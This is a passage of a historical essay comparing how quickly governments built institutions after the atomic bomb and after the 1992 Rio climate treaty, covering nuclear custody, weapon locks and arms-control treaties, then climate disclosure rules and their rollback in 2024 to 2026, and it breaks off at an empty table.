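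Vandenberg replaced Kenney with Curtis LeMay, who found that his predecessors' tests had hidden the problem. In an account quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, LeMay recalled that practice bombing scores looked good because crews were flying at 12,000 to 15,000 feet, well below combat altitude, and aiming at easy-to-find targets that often carried reflectors. In January 1949, 41 months after Hiroshima, he ordered every available aircraft to make a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio, under realistic conditions. No crew completed the mission as briefed. According to a passage quoted by the blog Capitalist Imperialist Pig (2017), crews bombed by radar from 30,000 feet, many did not find the city, and those that did missed their targets by one to two miles. At that distance, a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki would have done only marginal damage.

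LeMay's description of the exercise as one of the darkest nights in American military aviation calls for some caution, because he wanted to shock his crews out of their complacency and admitted that thunderstorms had made things harder. The poor bombing scores are harder to dismiss. Strategic Air Command was created in 1946, so a count of new organisations would date the air force's adaptation to that year, almost three years before the exercise.

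The system for detecting foreign tests did better. The Army gave the air force the job in September 1947, and a new unit tested its methods during the American tests in the Pacific the following year. It fitted weather aircraft with filters that caught radioactive dust. On 3 September 1949 one of these planes, flying between Japan and Alaska, picked up debris from the Soviet explosion of five days earlier, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The unit had shown that its system worked within two years of getting the job. That job was narrow and technical, and unlike the bomber command, the unit soon had a real event to test its work.

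### How much the bomb itself caused

The bomb did not cause everything on the list. Checking what was already under way before August 1945 is one way to identify its effects.

The National Security Act of 1947 put the armed services under a single secretary of defence, made the air force a separate service and created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency. It was the largest reorganisation of the period, but the bomb played a fairly small part in it. Pearl Harbor and wartime rivalry between the Army and the Navy had already persuaded many officials that the old arrangements were dangerous. The Army proposed a single department during the war, and the Navy secretary commissioned a rival plan in June 1945. The head of the wartime intelligence service had proposed a permanent successor in 1944. Airmen had been demanding an independent service since the 1920s. The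 bomb helped them because only aircraft could deliver it, but they would probably have won anyway because of their part in the war.

The bomb only partly explains Strategic Air Command. The Army Air Forces would have kept a long-range bomber force after the war anyway, and it created the command alongside separate ones for air defence and tactical aircraft. But the bomb made the command important, and a peacetime Congress would hardly have paid for what LeMay built without it. Bush's plan for a science foundation reached the Senate on 19 July 1945, before Hiroshima, and Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until May 1950, so the bomb is unlikely to have sped it up. The bomb did create a new profession, as civilian strategists such as Bernard Brodie, some of them at the air force's research contractor RAND, began to work out what nuclear weapons were for.

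The Cold War's influence is harder to separate out. According to the museum's history, research and production slowed after 1945 and picked up again with the Truman Doctrine of March 1947, which committed the United States to containing communism, and the Berlin blockade of 1948. The stockpile hardly grew in the first two years and climbed steeply afterwards. International tension also influenced the General Advisory Committee's debate in February 1947. Oppenheimer hoped to put power reactors first, to show the public that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Fermi argued that the international situation left no choice but to put weapons first, and most members came to agree, out of duty rather than enthusiasm.

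Cold War rivalry explains the timing of the build-up better than the existence of the bomb does, because the bomb existed throughout. But new reactors and designs take years, so some of the growth after 1947 would have come later than the decision to build, whatever its motive. The bomb also helped cause the Cold War, through Soviet fear of the American monopoly and quarrels over international control such as the one that sank the Baruch Plan, so the Cold War's effects are partly indirect effects of the bomb.

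On 31 January 1950, in response to the Soviet test, Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb and ordered the review that produced NSC-68. The paper called for a large and rapid build-up of nuclear and conventional forces. Truman did not accept it straight away because he wanted to know what it would cost. North Korea invaded the South in June, and he had adopted the paper by the end of September. He might not have done so without the war. Defence spending roughly tripled over the next few years.

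That leaves a shorter list of institutions that would not have existed without the bomb: the Atomic Energy Commission and the Act that created it, the joint committee of Congress, the detection system, and the Soviet and British programmes. The record supports the claim that governments adapted quickly in these cases, but they were mostly learning to make and use nuclear weapons and to detect other countries' weapons. The main exceptions are civilian control and secrecy.

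The pace looks slower when measured from Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act one day short of seven years later. Counting from the letter, the United States took about ten years to build an effective detection system and a stockpile in the hundreds, and for three of those years it was spending on a wartime scale. Hiroshima is a fairer starting point for Congress, because nearly all its members learned of the bomb in August 1945 and they had a law within a year. It is a less fair one for the factories and laboratories that the law transferred, which the Army had been building since 1942.

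## What took longer than five years in the nuclear case

The United Nations took up nuclear weapons almost as quickly as Congress did. The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control in November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks in December. On 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to work on the issue. Apart from a 1959 agreement on Antarctica, the first treaty to restrict what the nuclear powers did with their weapons came into force in October 1963, almost 18 years after the commission was created.

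### Plans for international control

Scientists proposed international control before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Roosevelt came away from their meeting mainly wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. That September Bush and Conant warned the secretary of war that secrecy could start an arms race and that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such ideas became American policy within two years.

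In January 1946 the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, which asked a panel led by Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientist, for a plan. In March the panel produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which rejected a system based on inspection alone, since inspectors would have to guess whether a national factory was peaceful. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, so that any such plant in national hands would be a violation in itself. The authority would also do its own weapons research. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that nobody had a head start if the scheme collapsed.

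The panel wrongly assumed that treating nuclear fuel could make it useless for bombs and that uranium was rare enough to control. By the 1950s prospectors had found plenty of uranium.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote the plan. On 14 June 1946 he offered the UN commission a version that left more of the mining and refining to private companies, promised swift punishment for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining advantages, its secret research and its secret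 uranium supplies, before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

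At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council returned the problem to the commission in March 1947. The commission tried again that September, and in May 1948 it concluded that the two sides could not agree on atomic energy until they cooperated more widely. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, dates the end of the talks to November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet test. The General Assembly formally dissolved the commission in January 1952.

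### Was failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. The hardest problem was inspection. Any system thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where the Soviet factories were. Any ordering of the plan's stages would also have favoured one side at the start. Support in Washington was weak, because many officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected the American monopoly to last (one war plan assumed it would last until 1956). Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb, and quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran were eroding the trust left over from the war.

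The effort to agree on international control was also muddled. Baruch focused on the veto, which hardly mattered because other countries could respond to a violation however the Security Council voted. Many of the scientists who might have scrutinised the international plan spent 1946 lobbying over the Atomic Energy Act. The Act was one of the fastest institutional changes of the period, and it drew attention away from international control, which was the slowest.

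Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success required a very different world, such as one where Soviet leaders accepted a junior position or the two powers had equal forces. Others put more weight on American mistakes. Wu criticises the negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Oppenheimer thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly and at the highest level. He also saw a contradiction in preaching openness while guarding secrets.

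Later events suggest that neither American mistakes nor Stalin's character was the decisive obstacle to control of nuclear weapons. The American monopoly ended in 1949 and Stalin died in 1953, but Soviet leaders still kept Western inspectors out. Summerscales describes how the deadlock eased when satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling let each side watch the other from a distance. The two powers did not accept inspectors at each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe are therefore probably right about inspection.

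The timing is also evidence against blaming Baruch, because Stalin ordered the building of a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb.

Their judgement is weaker if it means that no agreement was possible. They caution that this is a single case and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Any failed negotiation can look bound to fail once somebody has listed the obstacles. The judgement also concerns a very ambitious scheme, and smaller agreements needed less trust. In 1952 Vannevar Bush urged the US government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would test. Each side could have detected a violation from abroad, so the agreement would not have required inspectors in the Soviet Union. The Truman administration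 went ahead with the test in November without proposing the agreement to Stalin, who might well have refused it.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that such extreme proposals were taken seriously partly because the war had discredited ordinary politics and partly because atomic scientists had so much prestige. The support did not last, and by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had. Both governments were by then negotiating mainly for propaganda.

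### The agency and the treaties

President Eisenhower revived part of the plan in December 1953 when he proposed an international agency to share nuclear materials for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in July 1957, nearly 12 years after Hiroshima. Summerscales calls it a weaker version of the 1946 authority, since it inspects nuclear facilities instead of owning them. Eisenhower's programme also helped to spread the knowledge it was supposed to make safe. For example, India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

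The test ban began with an accident in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected and dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing the next month. The nuclear powers began negotiating in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 both governments wanted an agreement, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 therefore banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes. France and China refused to sign.

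Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. The main obstacle was Germany, because the United States was considering a shared NATO nuclear force that would include West German crews, and the Soviet Union would not sign anything that allowed it. Countries without the bomb also wanted something in return for agreeing not to get it, including help with nuclear power and a promise by the nuclear states to work towards disarmament. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, and it came into force in March 1970. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States had held more than 10,000 since 1959. The two superpowers agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

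### Who held the weapons and who could use them

The Atomic Energy Act gave civilians custody of the bombs, and the armed forces took 20 years to get it back. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) gives the military's account. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, told Lilienthal that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs unless they held them. Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The secretary of defense, James Forrestal, took the dispute to Truman on 21 July 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade, but Truman refused to transfer the stockpile.

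Despite Truman's refusal, custody passed to the military in stages. By 1950 one permanent storage site had 11 commission staff and about 500 military staff who guarded, inspected and assembled the weapons. That summer, after the Korean War began, Truman let the armed forces store bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. In April 1951 he released a small number of cores to the Air Force, which moved them to Guam in June. The commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, had expected to advise him first, but Truman had already decided. One commissioner called civilian custody "an empty concept." In September 1952 Truman gave the Department of Defense custody of weapons abroad, along with as many at home as it needed for readiness. By 1959 the department held all the weapons at the services' own storage sites, and in 1967 it received the rest of the finished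 stockpile.

The rule about who could order an attack came sooner. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his approval. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, adopted in September 1948, put the president's authority in writing. But by 1959 Eisenhower had authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington.

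Written rules did not physically stop anyone from using a weapon. In late 1960 members of the congressional joint committee toured NATO bases where allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs, and they were alarmed at how little prevented foreign crews from using the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy wondered whether American control over the bombs "actually conformed to law," and he stopped sending more to allied forces until there were plans to fit locks. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* records that in April 1961 he issued separate orders on protecting weapons in Europe from unauthorised use and on the procedure for ordering their use.

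His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed the possible purposes of a lock in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). A lock could stop a disturbed individual, meet the legal requirement for American control, prevent troops from firing without orders in a crisis, or defeat an organised group that had seized a weapon. Wiesner thought the available locks would help against disturbed individuals and unordered firing but could not be guaranteed to defeat an organised group. Aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a numerical code. For some other weapons, the arming plug would sit in a safe that could destroy its contents. The locks' effectiveness depended on the rules about who held the codes, because a commander could return to the old arrangement by giving a code to the officer standing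 next to the weapon.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest of five options for installing locks on nuclear weapons, covering every American nuclear weapon in NATO commands. Wiesner expected the work to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. The cost was trivial and the basic hardware already existed, but no president had previously wanted the locks more than he feared that they would slow a response to an attack. Even then, Kennedy did not extend them to the whole arsenal. In August 1963 the government put off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles in the United States until it had studied whether they were practical, according to The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman*.

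Protection against accidents took longer still. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In 1968 the Defense Department required each new weapon to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over its life in normal storage and handling. The first bombs with a safety system designed to meet that standard entered the stockpile in the late 1970s.

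### Reactors and their regulator

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety. The conflict between these duties was obvious fairly soon. In 1957 a study for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Congress responded that year by capping the industry's liability for an accident, because companies would not build reactors without a cap.

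Britain acted faster. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in October 1957 spread radioactive material over northern England, Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959 and the government set up an inspectorate. The law did not cover reactors run by the government's atomic energy authority, which had operated Windscale.

The United States had no comparable accident, and its nuclear industry stayed small until the mid-1960s, when utilities began ordering large plants. In 1972 the commission held hearings on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor that loses its water. Some of its own experts testified that they doubted the systems would work as claimed, and critics said the commission could not police an industry it was also promoting. The 1973 oil embargo gave the government another reason to reorganise, because it wanted an agency devoted to energy research. Congress split the commission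 in October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975. The new commission had the mandate and the rules but lacked the capacity, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed in March 1979. A presidential inquiry concluded that the commission, as it then worked, could not ensure that plants were safe.

### Possessing the weapon and limiting its dangers

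Most of the institutions for making and using the bomb appeared within five years, but the main ones for limiting the dangers of nuclear technology came much later.

| Step | Date | Years after Hiroshima | Level | What held it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency opens | July 1957 | 12 | Mandate | Deadlock over inspection |
| Kennedy orders locks on weapons in NATO | June 1962 | 17 | Mandate | Fear of delay in wartime |
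| Partial Test Ban Treaty in force | October 1963 | 18 | Rule | Value of tests and disputes over inspectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | March 1970 | 25 | Rule | West Germany's role in NATO and demands from non-nuclear states |
| First US-Soviet limits on missiles in force | October 1972 | 27 | Rule | Soviet wish to catch up first |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission opens | January 1975 | 29 | Mandate | One agency both promoted and policed reactors |

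These delays of 12 to 29 years are long partly because they are all counted from Hiroshima. In 1945 there were no American bombs on European bases and no commercial reactors to regulate. The locks came about seven years after American nuclear weapons reached continental Europe, the test ban nine and a half years after the Pacific accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 17 years after the first full-scale American nuclear power plant. Counted this way, these three limits took about 7 to 17 years, which is still longer than five.

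The treaties took so long largely because they needed Soviet consent. The locks on the weapons and the reactor regulator needed no consent from outside the United States and its allies, but they were slow too. They required the government to restrain its own forces or its own agency, and it put this off for as long as the risk seemed tolerable.

Some important limits did come early. The Atomic Energy Act created civilian control within a year of Hiroshima, and Truman upheld it during the Berlin crisis despite strong pressure to give way. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission also set up a committee of scientists to review reactor safety, and the committee recommended keeping large reactors away from towns. These are exceptions, but the committee could only advise, and civilian custody of the weapons eroded within a few years, though the president kept authority over their use.

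According to a book extract published by CrimeReads, Truman told officials that he had ordered the use of the atomic bomb once and never wanted to do so again, and he linked this to his belief in a civilian commission. He did not use it in Korea, even when Chinese troops drove American forces into a long retreat. No later leader has used it either, and that restraint has probably protected more people than any treaty.

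For years, official US policy kept open the option of using nuclear weapons. In 1948 the National Security Council advised against deciding in advance whether to use the bomb, and thought the Soviet Union should never have the slightest reason to believe the United States would hold back. In October 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy that treated nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. Non-use depended at first on Truman's reluctance, and each president who chose it could have reversed it, so in its early years it was closer to a company's voluntary safety promise than to a rule. It became firmer over the following decades, as leaders and the public came to expect it.

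## Climate change from the Rio treaty to financial disclosure rules

The thirty-year figure is right for financial disclosure rules, which were only the last part of the response to climate change. New Zealand passed a law on climate disclosure in 2021, 29 years after Rio, and Britain's rules for large companies took effect in 2022. Governments already had a climate treaty in force two years after Rio and binding limits on emissions after 13 years. Since 2024 the United States and the European Union have cut back or abandoned much of what they adopted on disclosure.

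### From the climate panel to the Paris Agreement

In June 1988, during a hot and very dry summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had already begun. The IPCC first met that November and finished its first assessment in 1990. The UN General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December. Negotiators first met in February 1991 and adopted the text of the UN Framework Convention about fifteen months later, on 9 May 1992. More than 150 governments signed it at Rio in June, and it came into force on 21 March 1994, after fifty countries had ratified it.

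It therefore took five years and four months to get from the first meeting of a scientific panel to a treaty in force. That is close to the nuclear pace, and less than half the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took after Ireland first proposed it. Negotiators moved this fast partly by putting off the hardest question. The convention, which took effect in 1994, obliges member countries to count their emissions and report on their policies. It also mentions returning developed countries' emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but only as an aim, at the US government's insistence.

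Governments adopted binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which required developed countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The protocol could take effect only once developed countries accounting for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36%, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The other developed countries accounted for about 64%, but only about 46% without Russia, so the protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it. Russia did so in late 2004, and the protocol came into force in February 2005, more than seven years after governments had agreed the text.

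The EU's carbon market had opened six weeks earlier. Governments issue a limited number of permits, each good for one tonne of carbon dioxide. Power stations and factories can buy and sell these permits, and must hand in enough to cover what they emit. The market covered more than 11,000 sites and a little under half of the EU's carbon dioxide emissions.

The EU's carbon market began before governments had the capacity to run it well. In 2005 they had no reliable emissions figures for individual sites, so they relied heavily on companies' estimates when they handed out permits. The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had more permits than they needed. The price roughly halved within weeks, and by 2007 permits for that period were almost worthless. Still, the market's rules now required every large plant in the EU to measure its emissions and pay an independent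 verifier to check them, which gave governments the site-level figures they had lacked.

Britain's Climate Change Act of November 2008 set a target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised this to a 100% cut in net emissions. The Act required limits on emissions for each five-year period and created an independent committee to advise on them. It also let ministers ask infrastructure operators how they were preparing for a changing climate. About 100 organisations, including water companies, ports and the owner of the rail network, reported in the first round, around 2011. They existed to supply water or run trains, so their reporting on climate was a case of integration, 19 years after Rio.

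The Paris Agreement of December 2015 replaced negotiated limits with pledges that each country writes for itself. A country must submit a pledge every five years and report on its progress, but it does not have to meet the pledge. The agreement came into force in less than eleven months. The 1992 convention, which also let each government decide how much to cut, took effect quickly too, while the Kyoto Protocol, which set the amounts, took seven years.

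### How climate risk reached financial regulators

In September 2015 Mark Carney gave a speech on climate change at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. He was governor of the Bank of England and chaired the Financial Stability Board, through which the largest economies coordinate financial regulation. He described three ways climate change could cause financial losses. Physical risk is the risk that floods and storms destroy property. Transition risk is the risk that companies lose value as laws, technology or customer demand shift away from fossil fuels. Liability risk is the risk that people who have suffered losses may sue those they hold responsible. He noted that if governments kept warming below 2°C, companies could not burn most of the world's known fossil fuel reserves, so investors might be overvaluing the companies that owned them.

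He proposed a modest remedy, a single scheme for companies to disclose these risks. Investors could price the risks themselves if they had the information, but the almost 400 existing disclosure schemes produced results that were hard to compare. In December 2015, eight days before governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the Financial Stability Board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures under the businessman Michael Bloomberg. Its members came from banks, insurers, large companies, accounting firms and credit rating agencies. The task force published its recommendations in June 2017.

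The recommendations had no legal force, and companies followed them only in part. In its last report, in 2023, the task force reviewed more than 1,300 large companies and found that 58% had made at least five of its eleven recommended disclosures in the 2022 financial year, while only 4% had made all eleven.

Meanwhile some governments made disclosure compulsory. The month before Carney spoke, France had passed a law requiring large investors to report on climate or explain why they had not. New Zealand's law of October 2021 created the first national regime based on the task force's recommendations. It covered about 200 banks, insurers, fund managers and listed companies, for financial years starting in 2023 or later. In 2021 Britain began requiring disclosure from companies on the main part of its stock market, and in April 2022 it extended the duty to other large companies.

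Bank supervisors had acted a little earlier. In April 2019 the Bank of England told banks and insurers to make a senior manager responsible for climate risk and to include it in their ordinary risk management. It later tested how the largest firms would fare under several climate scenarios. April 2019 is probably a better date for integration in the strict sense than the date of any disclosure law, because the Bank's instructions changed what supervisors asked about in their normal work.

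In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board, a sister body to the board that writes the accounting rules most countries use, issued an international standard, IFRS S2, which incorporated the task force's recommendations. The standard binds companies only where a government or regulator adopts it, as Australia did for its largest companies from January 2025. The EU's own, broader law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, had been in force since January 2023. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, adopted a climate rule on 6 March 2024.

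### What a company has to disclose

IFRS S2 keeps the task force's four headings. Under governance, a company says who on its board oversees climate risk. Under strategy, it explains how climate risks affect its business and finances. Under risk management, it describes how it finds and ranks those risks. Under metrics and targets, it gives figures, including its emissions.

Suppose a cement maker emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, makes an annual profit of €300 million and gets most of its permits free. If it had to buy a permit for every tonne at €80, it would pay €400 million a year, more than its profit. Ordinary accounts would give an investor little warning of this, because they mostly record what the company has already paid. Under the standard, the company would have to explain this risk, test its plans against different climate scenarios and disclose, for example, any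 valuable plants on flood plains.

Emissions come in three "scopes." Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as the cement maker's kilns. Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else up and down the supply chain, such as the trucks of an outside haulier. For a bank or a supermarket, Scope 3 is usually by far the largest. It is also the hardest to measure, because other companies hold the data.

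The SEC's rule was narrower than IFRS S2. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists the rule's main requirements: significant climate risks and how the company manages them, any internal carbon price or scenario analysis, and a note in the audited accounts on the effects of severe weather. Larger companies also had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions if these mattered to investors. The SEC had proposed requiring some Scope 3 reporting in 2022 but dropped it from the final rule.

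The EU asked for much more. Under what it calls double materiality, a company has to report both how environmental and social problems affect its business and how its business affects the environment and society. Mondaq's *Simplification In Action* puts the number of possible data points at well over 1,000.

### Why finance came last

Financial regulators exist to protect investors and keep banks solvent, not to protect the climate, so they could address climate change only as a financial risk. Much of that risk did not exist until governments limited emissions. The cement maker's €400 million bill, for example, assumes a carbon market. It made little sense to ask companies about transition risk before Kyoto, the EU carbon market and the prospect of an agreement in Paris. Some of the thirty years went on steps that depended on earlier ones, and financial disclosure came near the end.

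Companies also needed a way to measure their emissions. The standard method, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, dates from 2001, and its detailed method for Scope 3 dates from 2011.

Carney's own explanation was that the worst damage from climate change falls beyond the period for which bankers, investors and politicians plan. Even central banks look only two or three years ahead when they set interest rates, and perhaps a decade ahead when they assess financial stability. Climate change affected insurers sooner, because they pay for storm damage as it happens. Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, was already writing about a warming atmosphere in 1973.

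These reasons explain transition risk better than physical risk. A regulator could have asked companies about flood-prone factories in the 1990s without any carbon market. In 2010, 18 years after Rio, the SEC published guidance explaining that its existing rules could already require companies to disclose climate risks. The guidance needed no new law, but it also created no new duty, and industry opposition helped prevent one for another 14 years.

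### The rules after 2024

The SEC suspended its rule 29 days after adopting it, while a federal appeals court considered lawsuits from business groups and Republican-led states. In March 2025, under new leadership, the agency voted to stop defending the rule. Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* (2025) reports that the agency told the court in July that it would neither review nor reconsider the rule, and asked for a ruling. In September the court refused to rule and told the agency to decide for itself.

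On 29 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal the rule entirely, arguing that the agency had lacked the legal authority to adopt it and that its costs outweighed the benefits to investors. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) counts more than 19,000 public comments, most of them copies of three form letters. At the end of August the agency told the court it was still reading them. The rule has never taken effect, and no company has reported under it. The 2010 guidance still applies.

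The largest listed companies, banks and insurers published their first reports under the EU's law in 2025, covering 2024. But in February 2025 the European Commission proposed to reduce the number of companies that must report, from about 50,000 to about 10,000 according to The Irish Times (2025). In April the EU postponed the duty by two years for companies that had not yet started. The final law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), went further than the proposal and limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. According to XBRL International's *CSRD revisions and digital reporting update from the European Commission*, that leaves about 6,500 companies, roughly 85% fewer than before.

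The new law came into force on 18 March 2026, a little over three years after the law it scaled back. Some companies will have reported only once or twice. Companies that had to start reporting for 2024 but now fall outside the limits are exempt for 2025 and 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. Companies still covered have less to report, because the EU published shorter standards in September 2026. These contain over 60% fewer compulsory data points, according to Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026).

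The Netherlands never enforced the original version of the EU reporting duty. Loyens & Loeff's *Update On Dutch CSRD Implementation* (2026) describes the third draft of the decree to put the duty into Dutch law, which the government sent to parliament in November 2026. Under the earlier plans, an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 Dutch companies would have had to report. The government now expects about 220, starting with the 2027 financial year.

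California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions starting in 2026 and their Scope 3 emissions starting in 2027. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. Business groups sued, arguing among other things that the laws violated their right to free speech. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* shows that an appeals court blocked SB 261 in November 2025, about six weeks before the first reports were due.

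The same court ruled on both laws on 9 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that American law gives less protection to commercial speech, roughly statements tied to a company's own business dealings. The judges treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech and let California require them. Scope 3 figures concern the conduct of other companies and often rest on estimates, so the judges applied a much stricter test, which California failed.

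SB 261 failed the same test. The judges reasoned that the law forced companies to express opinions on a politically contested subject, because a company writing a climate-risk report must predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should shape its plans.

The ruling is preliminary, and the case goes back to a lower court. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that the lower court must decide whether the Scope 3 duty can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it cannot, Morrison Foerster expects the whole law to be blocked, at least while the case continues.

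Of the two laws, SB 261 was much closer to what Carney had asked for, since investors can learn little about future losses from emissions figures alone. The EU has had similar trouble with forward-looking disclosures. In November 2025 it let companies that were already reporting wait until their 2027 reports to estimate the financial effects they expect from certain sustainability risks. Emissions reporting has proved easier to defend than loss predictions, although financial regulators were involved in order to get those predictions.

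The retreat followed a change of government in the United States and worries about competitiveness in Europe. Three Democratic commissioners voted for the SEC's rule in 2024 and two Republicans voted against it, according to AP's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026). When the commission proposed the repeal, it had three Republicans and no Democrats. In January 2026, the United States also left the Paris Agreement for the second time. EU lawmakers cited an official report that called sustainability reporting "a major source of regulatory burden." Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, a report for the campaign group Transparency International EU, argue that large companies and those with American ties had too much influence over the EU's cuts.

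### Rules lost and habits lost

Repealing a rule does not necessarily reverse integration. Most of the companies that the EU exempted had not begun to report, and the SEC's rule never changed anyone's routine, so in these cases governments stopped integration before it happened. Companies can still report voluntarily, and The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) predicts that investors will keep demanding the information. That forecast may be optimistic, since only 4% of the companies in the task force's last review were following all its recommendations when they were free to choose. Reports for 2025 and 2026 from companies the EU has exempted will be better evidence.

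American bank supervision is a clearer case of reversal, because regulators started to consider climate change in their ordinary work and then stopped. The Federal Reserve joined an international network of central banks working on climate risk in 2020 and left it in January 2025. In October 2023 the three main federal bank regulators issued principles on how large banks should manage climate risk, then withdrew them two years later.

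The United States may also lose some of its capacity to measure emissions. About 8,200 high-emitting sites report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, and in September 2025 the agency proposed ending most of this reporting. According to Simpson Thacher (2026), it has since moved the deadline for the 2025 figures to March 2027 while it considers more than 50,000 comments. In October 2026 Florida's attorney general sued First Street, a private provider of climate data whose flood and fire scores appear on property listing sites, claiming that the company exaggerates the risks and makes homes harder to sell.

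The reversal is largely American and, in a milder form, European. Other countries have kept going or gone further. The Bank of England replaced its 2019 expectations with more detailed ones in December 2025, and British regulators will require firms that rate companies' environmental and social record to get a licence from June 2028. More than 30 countries and territories have adopted IFRS S2 or are preparing to. New Zealand is a partial exception. Its government announced in October 2025 that it would exempt many companies from its pioneering disclosure law.

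### What "thirty years" hides

The table counts each step in calendar years from the Charney report of 1979, as the warning, and from Rio, as the commitment.

| Step | Year | Years after Charney | Years after Rio | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
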